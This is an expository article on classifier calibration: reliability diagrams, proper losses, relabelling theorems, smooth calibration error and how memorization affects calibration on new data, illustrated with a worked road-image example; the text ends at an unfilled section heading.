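# Calibration and the Uncertainty in a Model's Training Data

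## What it means for a model to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Meteorologists were checking their forecasts this way a century ago. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same check to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs or emails into categories.

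A plain classifier names one category, while a probabilistic classifier assigns every category a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to one. For a photograph of a road, it might output 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "none". A neural network computes a raw score for each category, which can be any real number, and then uses a fixed function to convert the scores into these numbers. With two categories, the function is usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a raw score z. With more, it is the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

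This arithmetic guarantees only that the numbers add up. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits in zip codes. If a bug is splattered across the page, the network still has to divide a total of one among the ten digits, because it has no output for "none of the above". Treating an output of 0.7 as a probability therefore requires evidence, and calibration is the usual test.

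### The definition and the reliability diagram

Write X for the input, Y for the outcome (1 if there is a pedestrian, 0 if there is none) and f(X) for the predicted probability, the number that the model gives to Y = 1. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs with frequency p. The upright bar means "given that", and the condition is the model's output, not the input itself. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), uses this definition for two categories. For three or more, researchers use several definitions that are not equivalent.

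Calibration is defined over groups of cases, so no single case can confirm or refute it. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues quote, that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong. One has to look at many days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about 80% of them.

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which has predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A model with continuous outputs rarely gives the same number twice, so the analyst sorts the predictions into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots one point for each bin, using the average predicted probability and the fraction of cases in which the outcome occurred. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the points fall below the diagonal at the high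 end and above it at the low end, the model is overconfident, meaning its predictions are more extreme than the frequencies warrant. The opposite pattern indicates underconfidence.

In 1920 Hallenbeck published a table that provides early data for a reliability diagram, grouping 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen forecasts lay between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%, so that point sits above the diagonal. In the 20 to 29% group, rain followed 23% of the forecasts, so that point sits close to the diagonal. The two highest groups both show a frequency of 100%, but each contains only one forecast. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a reliability diagram does not show how many cases are behind each point, and careful analysts print a histogram beside it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural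 Networks* (2021) points out that the diagram still has an advantage over any summary score, because it covers the whole range of confidence instead of compressing it into one number.

### Three sets in which to count

The P in the definition is a frequency over a set of cases, and three such sets matter here. The training pool is the finite set of labelled examples on which developers fit the model. The held-out pool is the set of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use to check or adjust the model. The population is the source of both pools, for instance every image that a certain camera would record on a certain city's roads. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the three with the usual assumption that each example is an independent draw from one unknown probability distribution.

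Textbooks define calibration over the population, which nobody can count. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) defines a perfectly calibrated classifier as one whose probabilities equal long-run frequencies, and points out that no experiment can establish that a classifier has this property. (It also requires the match at every input, a stricter standard than the one above.) In practice, researchers compare the predictions with frequencies in a finite test set and treat those frequencies as estimates. The estimates vary from sample to sample. If 20 of 200 images in one pool show a pedestrian, a fresh 200 from the same population will seldom contain exactly 20. A model can match the frequencies in its training pool and miss them in the population, so the statement that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the set.

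### One pool, two calibrated models

Suppose a training pool holds 1,000 road images, each labelled "pedestrian" or "none". The images fall into three kinds, and each model below gives the same answer for all images of one kind.

| Kind | Images | With a pedestrian | Frequency | By-kind model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 120 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
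| C | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | | |

The by-kind model is calibrated on this pool. It outputs 0.9 for 400 images, and 360 of them, or 90%, show a pedestrian. Its other two outputs also match the fraction of images that show a pedestrian. The constant model outputs 0.5 for all 1,000 images, and 500 of them show a pedestrian, so it is calibrated too. Its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

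*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that a model is calibrated if it sorts inputs into groups by any rule and answers with the frequency of the outcome in each group. If kinds A and B form one group, the frequency is 480 in 800, so a model that answers 0.6 for both and 0.1 for kind C is also calibrated. Putting all inputs in one group gives the constant model, and putting each distinct input in its own group gives the ideal model, which outputs the true probability for each input. A problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models between these extremes.

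Accuracy differs from calibration. It is the share of cases in which the category the model favours is the right one. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as "pedestrian", the by-kind model is right on 360 images of kind A, 280 of kind B and 180 of kind C, for an accuracy of 82%. The constant model favours neither category, and either guess is right half the time. A third model that predicts 0.99, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three kinds favours the same category as the by-kind model on every image, so its accuracy is also 82%. But it is badly overconfident. Pedestrians appear in 30% of the images to which it gives 0.1.

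### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. In its common two-outcome form, it is the average of (f(X) − Y)² over all cases, and lower is better. For kind A, the by-kind model scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of 360 images and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each of the other 40, an average of 0.09. Its averages for kinds B and C are 0.21 and 0.09. Weighting the three averages by the number of images gives 0.138 for the whole pool. The constant model scores 0.25 on every image and therefore 0.25 overall.

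The Brier score is a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If the true probability is 0.9 and the model predicts s, the expected penalty is 0.9(1 − s)² + 0.1s², which simplifies to (s − 0.9)² + 0.09. This is lowest only at s = 0.9, so predicting a higher or lower probability increases the expected penalty. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also a proper loss, and developers commonly train neural networks to minimize it.

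The rearranged formula has two terms, calibration loss and refinement loss. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a similar split for proper losses in general. Calibration loss is the penalty for the distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Refinement loss is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes. The by-kind and constant models both have a calibration loss of zero, so their scores of 0.138 and 0.25 are entirely refinement loss. The overconfident model scores about 0.159, of which 0.138 is refinement loss and 0.021 is calibration loss.

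The survey also splits the same score into the loss that even the ideal model would incur and the loss from falling short of that ideal. In its worked example, with ten cases and three categories, a Brier score of 0.71 (in Brier's original form, which sums over the categories) consists of 0.19 calibration loss and 0.52 refinement loss. Correcting the calibration perfectly would therefore lower the score to 0.52, which is still 0.07 above the ideal model's score of 0.45.

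### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains for given inputs no matter how many examples one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of either could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can resolve only the uncertainty about the word through study, such as by checking a dictionary.

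The pool of road images involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If an image of kind B offers no evidence beyond its kind about whether a pedestrian is there, more images will leave the prediction near 0.3, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. For kind C, 200 images are too few to determine whether the population frequency is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.13. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more images of kind C would reduce it.

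The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two categories that overlap when the model receives one measurement but separate cleanly when it receives a second. The second measurement removes uncertainty that no amount of the original data could. Researchers also use the terms somewhat inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities that different researchers all call epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the conditions of use reduces the uncertainty, but one observation obtained another way removes it. This is why the definition above mentions knowledge as well as data.

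### From rain to pedestrians

Machine learning took the idea of calibration from weather forecasting. Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to state probabilities they didn't believe, and in the 1970s the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler worked with reliability diagrams like those used today. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana applied the diagrams to small neural networks and found that the networks were well calibrated on two-category tasks.

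Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise twelve years later with larger networks and got a different result. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. That result prompted many papers on correcting overconfidence, but it does not hold for every later design. A 2021 comparison cited in *VOLTA* (2026) found that two newer types of image network, MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still names overconfidence as a reason why model probabilities are unreliable in safety-critical uses.

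Developers want models to be calibrated because people or other systems act on the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues open with the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking if its detection network is unsure whether there is an obstruction ahead. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses human operators, who need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. Rudner and Toner describe a doctor with a patient's eye scan. A 0.1% chance of disease and a 30% chance call for different follow-up, but a classifier would report "healthy" for both.

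Calibrated probabilities also make it easy to set a rule for action. If missing a pedestrian is four times as bad as braking needlessly (the ratio would be far higher in real traffic), the rule that minimizes expected harm is to brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. With the by-kind model, the car brakes for kinds A and B. With the overconfident model, which gives kind B a probability of 0.1, the car doesn't brake in any of the 400 kind B scenes, 120 of which contain a pedestrian. The two models have the same accuracy, and only a calibration check would have revealed the difference.

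### Two claims

Calibration can easily seem like all one could want from a model's uncertainty. *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (2026) calls calibration the central objective of uncertainty quantification. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) describes a well-calibrated model as one whose uncertainty estimates are "statistically faithful".

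A model can be well calibrated on cases like its training data and still fail to recognise where those data provide too little evidence, as an experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues shows. They tested six methods on synthetic data, for which they knew the true probabilities, and all six were reasonably well calibrated on test cases resembling the training data. They then moved the test cases away from the bulk of the training data, where the models had little or no evidence. None of the four methods based on deep learning gave uncertainties that consistently reflected this lack of evidence. The study covers only three datasets, and Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from it.

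The constant model is a simpler example of the same thing. Its answer of 0.5 exactly matches the frequency in the pool, but doesn't reflect the three kinds of image, their different frequencies, or the smaller number of examples of kind C. It is therefore one claim that a model's probabilities match frequencies, meaning that among the cases in a stated set that receive probability p, the outcome occurs a fraction p of the time. It is another claim that the model represents the uncertainty in its training data, meaning both the variation in outcomes in the examples and the limits of what that number of examples can establish.

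## How training matches predicted probabilities to label frequencies

Developers train a classifier to minimize a loss, usually cross-entropy, on the training pool. They rarely train it to be calibrated, but its predicted probabilities often end up close to the label frequencies because of how the loss is calculated.

### One probability for many examples

Suppose a model cannot tell n training examples apart. The examples may be identical, or the model may ignore whatever distinguishes them. Either way, it gives all of them the same predicted probability s. If k of them have outcome 1, each of those k adds −ln s to the cross-entropy, and each of the other n − k adds −ln(1 − s). The total is

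L(s) = −k ln s − (n − k) ln(1 − s).

The slope of the loss is −k/s + (n − k)/(1 − s). This is zero when k(1 − s) = (n − k)s, which simplifies to s = k/n. The slope is negative below k/n and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at k/n, the frequency of the outcome among these n examples. Squared error and every other strictly proper loss, meaning a proper loss with only one minimum, are also lowest at k/n.

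Of the 400 road images of kind A, 360 show a pedestrian. If a model gives all 400 the same probability of a pedestrian, its average cross-entropy per image is 0.325 at a probability of 0.9, 0.362 at 0.8 and 0.470 at 0.99. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly reduces the penalty on each of the 360 images with a pedestrian, but it doubles the penalty on each of the other 40, from 2.3 to 4.6. Although every label is 0 or 1, the average penalty is lowest at 0.9, the fraction of images that show a pedestrian.

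Training approaches that balance in small steps. For each example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score is the predicted probability minus the label. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) uses this fact to connect training with calibration. Each kind A image with a pedestrian therefore pushes the shared score up in proportion to 1 − s, and each one without a pedestrian pushes it down in proportion to s. At s = 0.5, the upward pushes total 180 and the downward pushes total 20, so the score rises. At s = 0.9, both total 36, and the score stops moving.

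The simplest example is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores one number for each group. Because each number can be set separately, minimizing the loss sets it to the label frequency in its group. If the groups were the three kinds of road image, the tree would be the by-kind model, with outputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Where the match fails

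Most models cannot set the probability for each group separately, because all their outputs depend on the same parameters. Logistic regression with a single numerical input x, for example, applies the sigmoid to the raw score ax + b. The result is an S-shaped curve whose steepness and position depend on the parameters a and b. Changing a to improve the prediction at one input also changes the predictions at almost all other inputs.

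The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, stated that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes cross-entropy. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes that claim and gives a counterexample with a single input, x. Half of all cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the ranges overlap, both outcomes are equally common. Logistic regression predicts outcome 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))), and minimizing the expected cross-entropy gives b = 0, by symmetry, and a ≈ 1.45.

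| Input x | Share of cases | True probability | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

The true probability rises in two jumps, while the fitted curve rises steadily. The outcome occurs in half of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 0.75 and in all of those to which it gives 0.85. The model is overconfident across most of the overlap and underconfident outside it. More data would not help, because the curve is already the best fit to the whole population.

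Logistic regression could have produced a calibrated model here, because setting a and b to zero gives a constant prediction of 0.5, which matches the overall frequency. But that prediction has an expected cross-entropy of 0.693, while the fitted curve has 0.424. Minimizing cross-entropy, a proper loss, therefore selects the fitted curve, which is more informative but miscalibrated. The true probabilities would achieve 0.347, but no choice of a and b can reproduce them.

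The fit does guarantee the weaker property that the average prediction equals the overall frequency of the outcome. At the minimum of the loss, the gradients for both parameters are zero, so the differences between prediction and label average zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by x. The predictions therefore can't be too high everywhere, but they can still be too high for some values of x and too low for others.

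### Calibration and relabelling

A simple rule repairs the fitted curve's errors. It replaces every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower output with 0 and every higher output with 1, which reduces the loss from 0.424 to 0.347. A rule κ that replaces each output v with another number κ(v) is called a relabelling. Because it depends only on the output, two cases to which the model gave the same probability still share the same value after relabelling.

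Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs lowers its expected loss.

To prove one direction, suppose the model is calibrated. Then the outcome occurs with frequency v among the cases where the model outputs v. A proper loss, averaged over these cases, is lowest when the output is v, so replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower it. This holds for every output, so applying κ cannot lower the average loss over all cases.

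Conversely, suppose the model is not calibrated. Then, for some share of the cases, the output differs from the frequency of the outcome among cases with that output. Let κ replace every output with that frequency. The average loss falls in each group where the output and the frequency differed and stays the same in the others, so the average loss over all cases falls.

The overconfident model of the road images gives 0.99, 0.1 and 0.01 to the three kinds of image. Relabelling these outputs as 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 lowers its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.138. The constant model has only one output, 0.5, and changing it to any other number raises the score. A calibrated model can still have a high loss, but relabelling its outputs cannot lower that loss.

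*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) credits the basic result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who proved it for squared error in 1998 in work on forecasting. The result applies to any set of cases that one averages over, including the training pool.

Relabelling a decision tree's outputs changes only the numbers stored for its groups, so the result is another tree of the same shape. If a relabelling could lower the loss, the original tree was not the best fit. But relabelling the S-shaped curve of logistic regression generally produces a curve that logistic regression cannot represent, so relabelling may lower the loss even for the best fit.

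### Measuring a near miss

The exact result is too strict for neural networks. A network rarely outputs the same probability twice, so each output may belong to a single image, for which the label frequency is 0 or 1. Under the exact definition, the network is then badly miscalibrated, and a sufficiently irregular function could map every output to the correct label.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only relabellings that move each output v to v + η(v), where the shift η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes no faster than v itself. For example, two outputs that differ by 0.05 can receive shifts that differ by at most 0.05. The post-processing gap, or pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such a relabelling can achieve.

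They compare the gap with the smooth calibration error, or smCE, a measure that Sham Kakade and Foster introduced in earlier work. To calculate it, take the difference between outcome and prediction in each case, multiply it by a weight η(f(X)) that depends only on the prediction, and average over all cases. The weights lie between −1 and 1 and obey the same speed limit. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any such weights produce:

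smCE = max over η of E[(Y − f(X)) · η(f(X))].

If outcomes above and below the prediction cancel out near every output value, no gentle weighting can produce a large average. The measure is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. The two quantities bound each other:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

The proof starts by shifting the prediction by η, which turns the squared error (Y − f)² into (Y − f)² − 2(Y − f)η + η². On average, the middle term reduces the loss by at most 2 smCE, and the last term never reduces it, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, we choose weights η for which the average of (Y − f)η is some number β, and shift each prediction by βη. The middle term now reduces the average loss by 2β², and the last term adds at most β² because no weight exceeds 1 in size, so the loss falls by at least β².

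For the overconfident model, the best weights are 1 at the outputs 0.01 and 0.1, where pedestrians are more common than predicted. At 0.99, where they are less common, a negative weight would be better, but the speed limit allows nothing below 0.11. The smooth calibration error is 0.094. Gentle relabelling can lower the Brier score by about 0.021, between the theorem's limits of 0.009 and 0.188. These limits are far apart, but Błasiok and colleagues show by example that neither constant in the theorem can be improved.

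Networks usually train on cross-entropy, for which the relabelling has to be applied to the raw scores. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 for two equally common inputs, and a model outputs almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error (smCE) is only about 0.05. But its expected cross-entropy grows without limit as the outputs approach 0 and 1, and so does the amount by which relabelling the probabilities could reduce it. If the relabelling is restricted to gentle shifts of at most 4 in the raw score, similar bounds hold for a version of smCE defined on raw scores.

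A model can also have a small smooth calibration error and still lead to serious mistakes for someone who acts on a threshold. Suppose a model gives 0.49 to every scene with a pedestrian and 0.51 to every scene without one, and both kinds of scene are equally common. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because moving each output by 0.01, to 0.5, would make it perfectly calibrated. But a car that brakes when the output is above 0.5 would be wrong every time. Gopalan and colleagues show that for some proper losses, relabelling the predictions can greatly reduce the loss however small the smooth calibration error is. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) traces the problem to how abruptly decisions change at a threshold.

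### Why deep networks may come close

By the theorem, whether a network is calibrated depends on whether a gentle relabelling could still lower its loss. A network consists of layers of simple computations, each working on the output of the one before, and a few extra layers can carry out a gentle relabelling. If adding those layers would noticeably lower the loss, the developers of a leading model would probably have added them and trained again. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as one reason such networks are often well calibrated.

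Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture that the training algorithm makes these improvements itself, though they call the idea speculative. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, and in a deep network a gentle relabelling may require only a simple adjustment. If so, training would normally make that adjustment before it ended.

Part of the argument can be made exact. Suppose developers choose, from some family of models, the one that minimizes squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as the number of layers. Suppose also that relabelling any model in the family gives another member of the family and adds at most 1 to its complexity. Relabelling the chosen model then raises the complexity penalty by at most λ. If it reduced squared error by more than λ, the relabelled model would have had a lower total, and the developers would have chosen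 it instead. So pGap is at most λ, and the smooth calibration error, smCE, is at most √λ. With λ = 0.01, smCE is at most 0.1.

This argument concerns the population, but developers have only a sample from it. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a version for the training pool, using a common penalty on the size of the fitted function. On the pool, smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most √(λ + e), where λ is the weight on the penalty and e is how far the loss plus penalty is above its minimum when training stops.

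The proof again requires that relabelling never produces a model outside the family, a condition that is easy to violate. Fujisawa and Futami examined kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. With the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity, the condition holds when the input is a single number but fails when it consists of several. With the Gaussian kernel, another standard measure, it fails in both cases. They still proved a bound for these methods, but it shrinks more slowly as the pool grows. They also found that a very strong penalty made one of their models predict the overall frequency of the outcome for every input. Its calibration error fell almost to zero, but its predictions were as uninformative as the constant model's.

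No one has proved that ordinary training makes a realistic deep network satisfy the condition. The best evidence comes from language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model with cross-entropy to predict the next token, and often train it further on other objectives. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the relabelling theorem to many categories and tested its implications in more than 650 evaluations. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

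Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and a version trained further with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a third that was also trained with direct preference optimization. That method trains a model towards the answers people preferred, and its loss is not proper. The result fits the theory, but the third version had also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

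Step-by-step reasoning provided a sharper test. To adjust its confidence in an answer, a model must predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it is likely to reach. That is hard if the answer depends on a long calculation. As Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted, base models that were calibrated on mathematics questions when answering directly became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. They were underconfident because the most common answer was usually right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives.

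### From relabelling to subgroups

Ruling out relabellings does not rule out the constant model, because a relabelling cannot use the input. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) covers corrections that do use the input. Its result is about multicalibration, which means calibration within many subgroups at once, here every subgroup that a small network of k nodes (single computing units) can pick out. For any tolerance α, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of a larger network size n, any n-node network whose squared error is within ε of the minimum for that size has a calibration error of at most √(α + ε) on all those subgroups.

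The reasoning resembles the proof of the lower bound on pGap. If a network has an error of size β on some subgroup, a larger network can correct the predictions there by including the small network that identifies the subgroup, which reduces the loss by at least β². This larger network has n + k + 2 nodes. So if the error is large, either the original network was not close to the best of its size, or networks with k + 2 more nodes can do much better. Such large improvements cannot happen at many sizes, because the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0.

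The constant model fails this test if a small network can recognize kind A. Kind A makes up 40% of the pool, and the constant model's output there is 0.4 too low, so β is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Some correction is therefore guaranteed to lower the loss by at least 0.16² = 0.0256. Low loss in a flexible family of networks thus excludes many calibrated but uninformative models, even if no network in the family can represent the true probabilities.

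In practice the guarantee is modest. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, it can fail for up to 10,200 network sizes, and for other sizes it limits the error to about 0.1. The error weights each subgroup by its size, so for kind C, which makes up a fifth of the images, that limit would still permit an average gap of 0.5 between prediction and frequency. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the lowest loss possible for the network's size, which nobody can guarantee for stochastic gradient descent. The paper warns against concluding that fairness between groups "comes for free" from minimizing loss.

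### A model that memorizes its labels

All these results describe a model that reaches a low loss, but on a finite pool, a flexible enough model can reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing the labels. Suppose each of the 1,000 road images differs from the others in at least a few pixels, and the model can tell them all apart. Each image is then its own group, with n = 1 and k equal to 0 or 1, so the frequency k/n is the label. The model that minimizes the loss outputs 1 for every training image with a pedestrian and 0 for every training image without one.

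This memorizing model is perfectly calibrated on the training pool because it gives a probability of 1 to the 500 images that show a pedestrian and 0 to the 500 that don't. A network with a sigmoid output can only approach these values, but each training step pushes its probabilities closer to them.

| Model | Outputs on the pool | Brier score | Score after the best relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
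| Constant | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.1 or 0.01 | 0.159 | 0.138 |
| By-kind | 0.9, 0.3 or 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Memorizing | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The memorizing model also has a smooth calibration error of zero. Its predictions always match the labels, so it is calibrated in every subgroup of the training pool and would pass any other check of predictions against labels there. These checks don't measure how it performs on new images.

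The memorizing model's outputs nevertheless omit the mix of labels within kind B. Of the 400 images of that kind, 120 show a pedestrian and 280 do not. The by-kind model reflects this mix by giving each image a probability of 0.3. The memorizing model gives the 120 images with a pedestrian a probability of 1 and the other 280 a probability of 0, which leaves no uncertainty about any of them.

People use a model on images that nobody has labelled, so they face uncertainty that they would not face if they only wanted to look up the known labels of the training images. If all they know about a new image is that it belongs to kind B, the pool provides a record of 120 pedestrians in 400 images. The by-kind model and the memorizing model both match the frequencies in the pool exactly, but only the by-kind model's outputs reflect that record, so matching the frequencies is not enough to represent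 the pool's uncertainty.

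## Whether the match holds on data the model has not seen

The memorizing model has no stored label for a new road image. Suppose it copies the label of the most similar training image, which is always of the same kind as the new one, and that pedestrians are as common in new images of each kind as in the training pool. For kind A, both images show a pedestrian with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and neither does with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the copied label is right for 82% of new images. The same calculation gives 58% for kind B and 82% for kind C, for an overall accuracy of 72.4%.

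On new images, the model still outputs only 0 or 1, but more than a quarter of its outputs are wrong. Pedestrians appear in 72.4% of the new images it gives a probability of 1 and in 27.6% of those it gives 0. Its Brier score rises from 0 on the training pool to 0.276 on new images, which is worse than the constant model's 0.25.

### Two sources of miscalibration

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on new data into two parts. They use the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, and estimate it by sorting predictions into bins. For any model,

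test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

This is true of any two non-negative numbers, so it is not specific to neural networks. It is useful because the two terms have different causes. Training ECE depends on how closely training matched the probabilities to the labels in the pool, and the calibration generalization gap depends on how well that match carries over to new cases. The four road-image models illustrate the difference.

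| Model | Error rate, training pool | Error rate, new images | ECE, training pool | ECE, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 18% | 18% | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| By-kind | 18% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Memorizing | 0% | 27.6% | 0 | 0.276 |

The overconfident model is equally miscalibrated on both sets, so its gap is zero. The memorizing model's miscalibration comes entirely from the gap. It is right on only 72.4% of new images, and because it gives every answer a probability of 1, its ECE there equals its error rate of 27.6%.

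### Reused images and fresh ones

To find out which term matters for real networks, Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than usual. They used CIFAR-5m, a collection of about six million small synthetic images made by an image generator and labelled by a large classifier. One of them, Preetum Nakkiran, had introduced it with other researchers in 2021. The main task was to distinguish cars from trucks. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 rounds, while others saw 10,000 fresh images in each round, a million in all. The amount of training was the same, but only the networks that reused images had the chance to memorize them. Those networks covered six families of design, including ResNets and Vision Transformers.

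A Vision Transformer trained on reused images had an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images for roughly the first 1,000 steps, even while it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. After that, its test error kept falling but its test ECE rose. By step 4,032, it placed most of its predictions in the highest confidence bin. Its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error, as with the memorizing model. When the model was trained on fresh images instead, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

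Carrell and colleagues conclude that networks trained with cross-entropy usually have a training ECE close to zero, even when they still misclassify many training images. They also conclude that the calibration generalization gap is usually no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. These conclusions imply that a network with similar error rates on training and test data will be well calibrated on test data. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiments with ten categories.

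They present both conclusions as informal and say neither is always true. They don't specify which settings count as usual or how close to zero is close enough. Logistic regression on the two overlapping ranges is a counterexample. With unlimited data, its error rate is the same on old and new cases, but its ECE is about 0.12 on both. The pattern therefore requires a model flexible enough to match the frequencies in its training pool.

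There is some theory behind the gap as well. If relabelling a model's outputs never takes it outside its family, Fujisawa and Futami prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

smCE on the population ≤ √(λ + e) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

The first term is their limit for the training pool. The last term is small for large pools. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.012. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its best member can match random labels. If a family can fit any labels, R is 1/2 and the middle term is 3. Smooth calibration error never exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks large enough to memorize their training pool.

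### Frequencies in the answers

A network that memorizes its labels can still reproduce their frequencies on new images, in the share of images it assigns to each label. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, as either "animal" or "object". They then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30% and trained a network until it fitted every label, including the false ones. On test images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and made few such mistakes with other animals, even though the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

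This network's answers for cats resembled random draws from their training labels. It would have made the fewest mistakes by classifying every cat as an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label. The memorizing model's answers on kind B also resemble random draws. It answers "pedestrian" for 30% of new kind B images, which matches the share of kind B training images that show one. But only 30% of the new images for which it answers "pedestrian" contain one.

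The mix of labels therefore appears in the model's answers across many images of kind B, but not in its output for any one of them. Nakkiran and Bansal examined only the chosen categories. The evidence about probabilities comes from Carrell and colleagues, whose networks gave their chosen answers probabilities near 1 once they had fitted every label.

One way to reveal the hidden uncertainty is to train a second network on a separate pool and measure how often the two agree. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that the rate of agreement on test images roughly equals the accuracy of either network. In the road example the two rates are exactly equal. Two memorizing models with separate training pools would agree on 72.4% of new images, because a second copied label matches the first as often as the true label does. But the comparison gives only an average over all images, and Nakkiran and Bansal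 warn that it becomes less reliable on inputs from a different source. They prove that the answers match the label frequencies for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, but the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

### Why studies of networks disagreed

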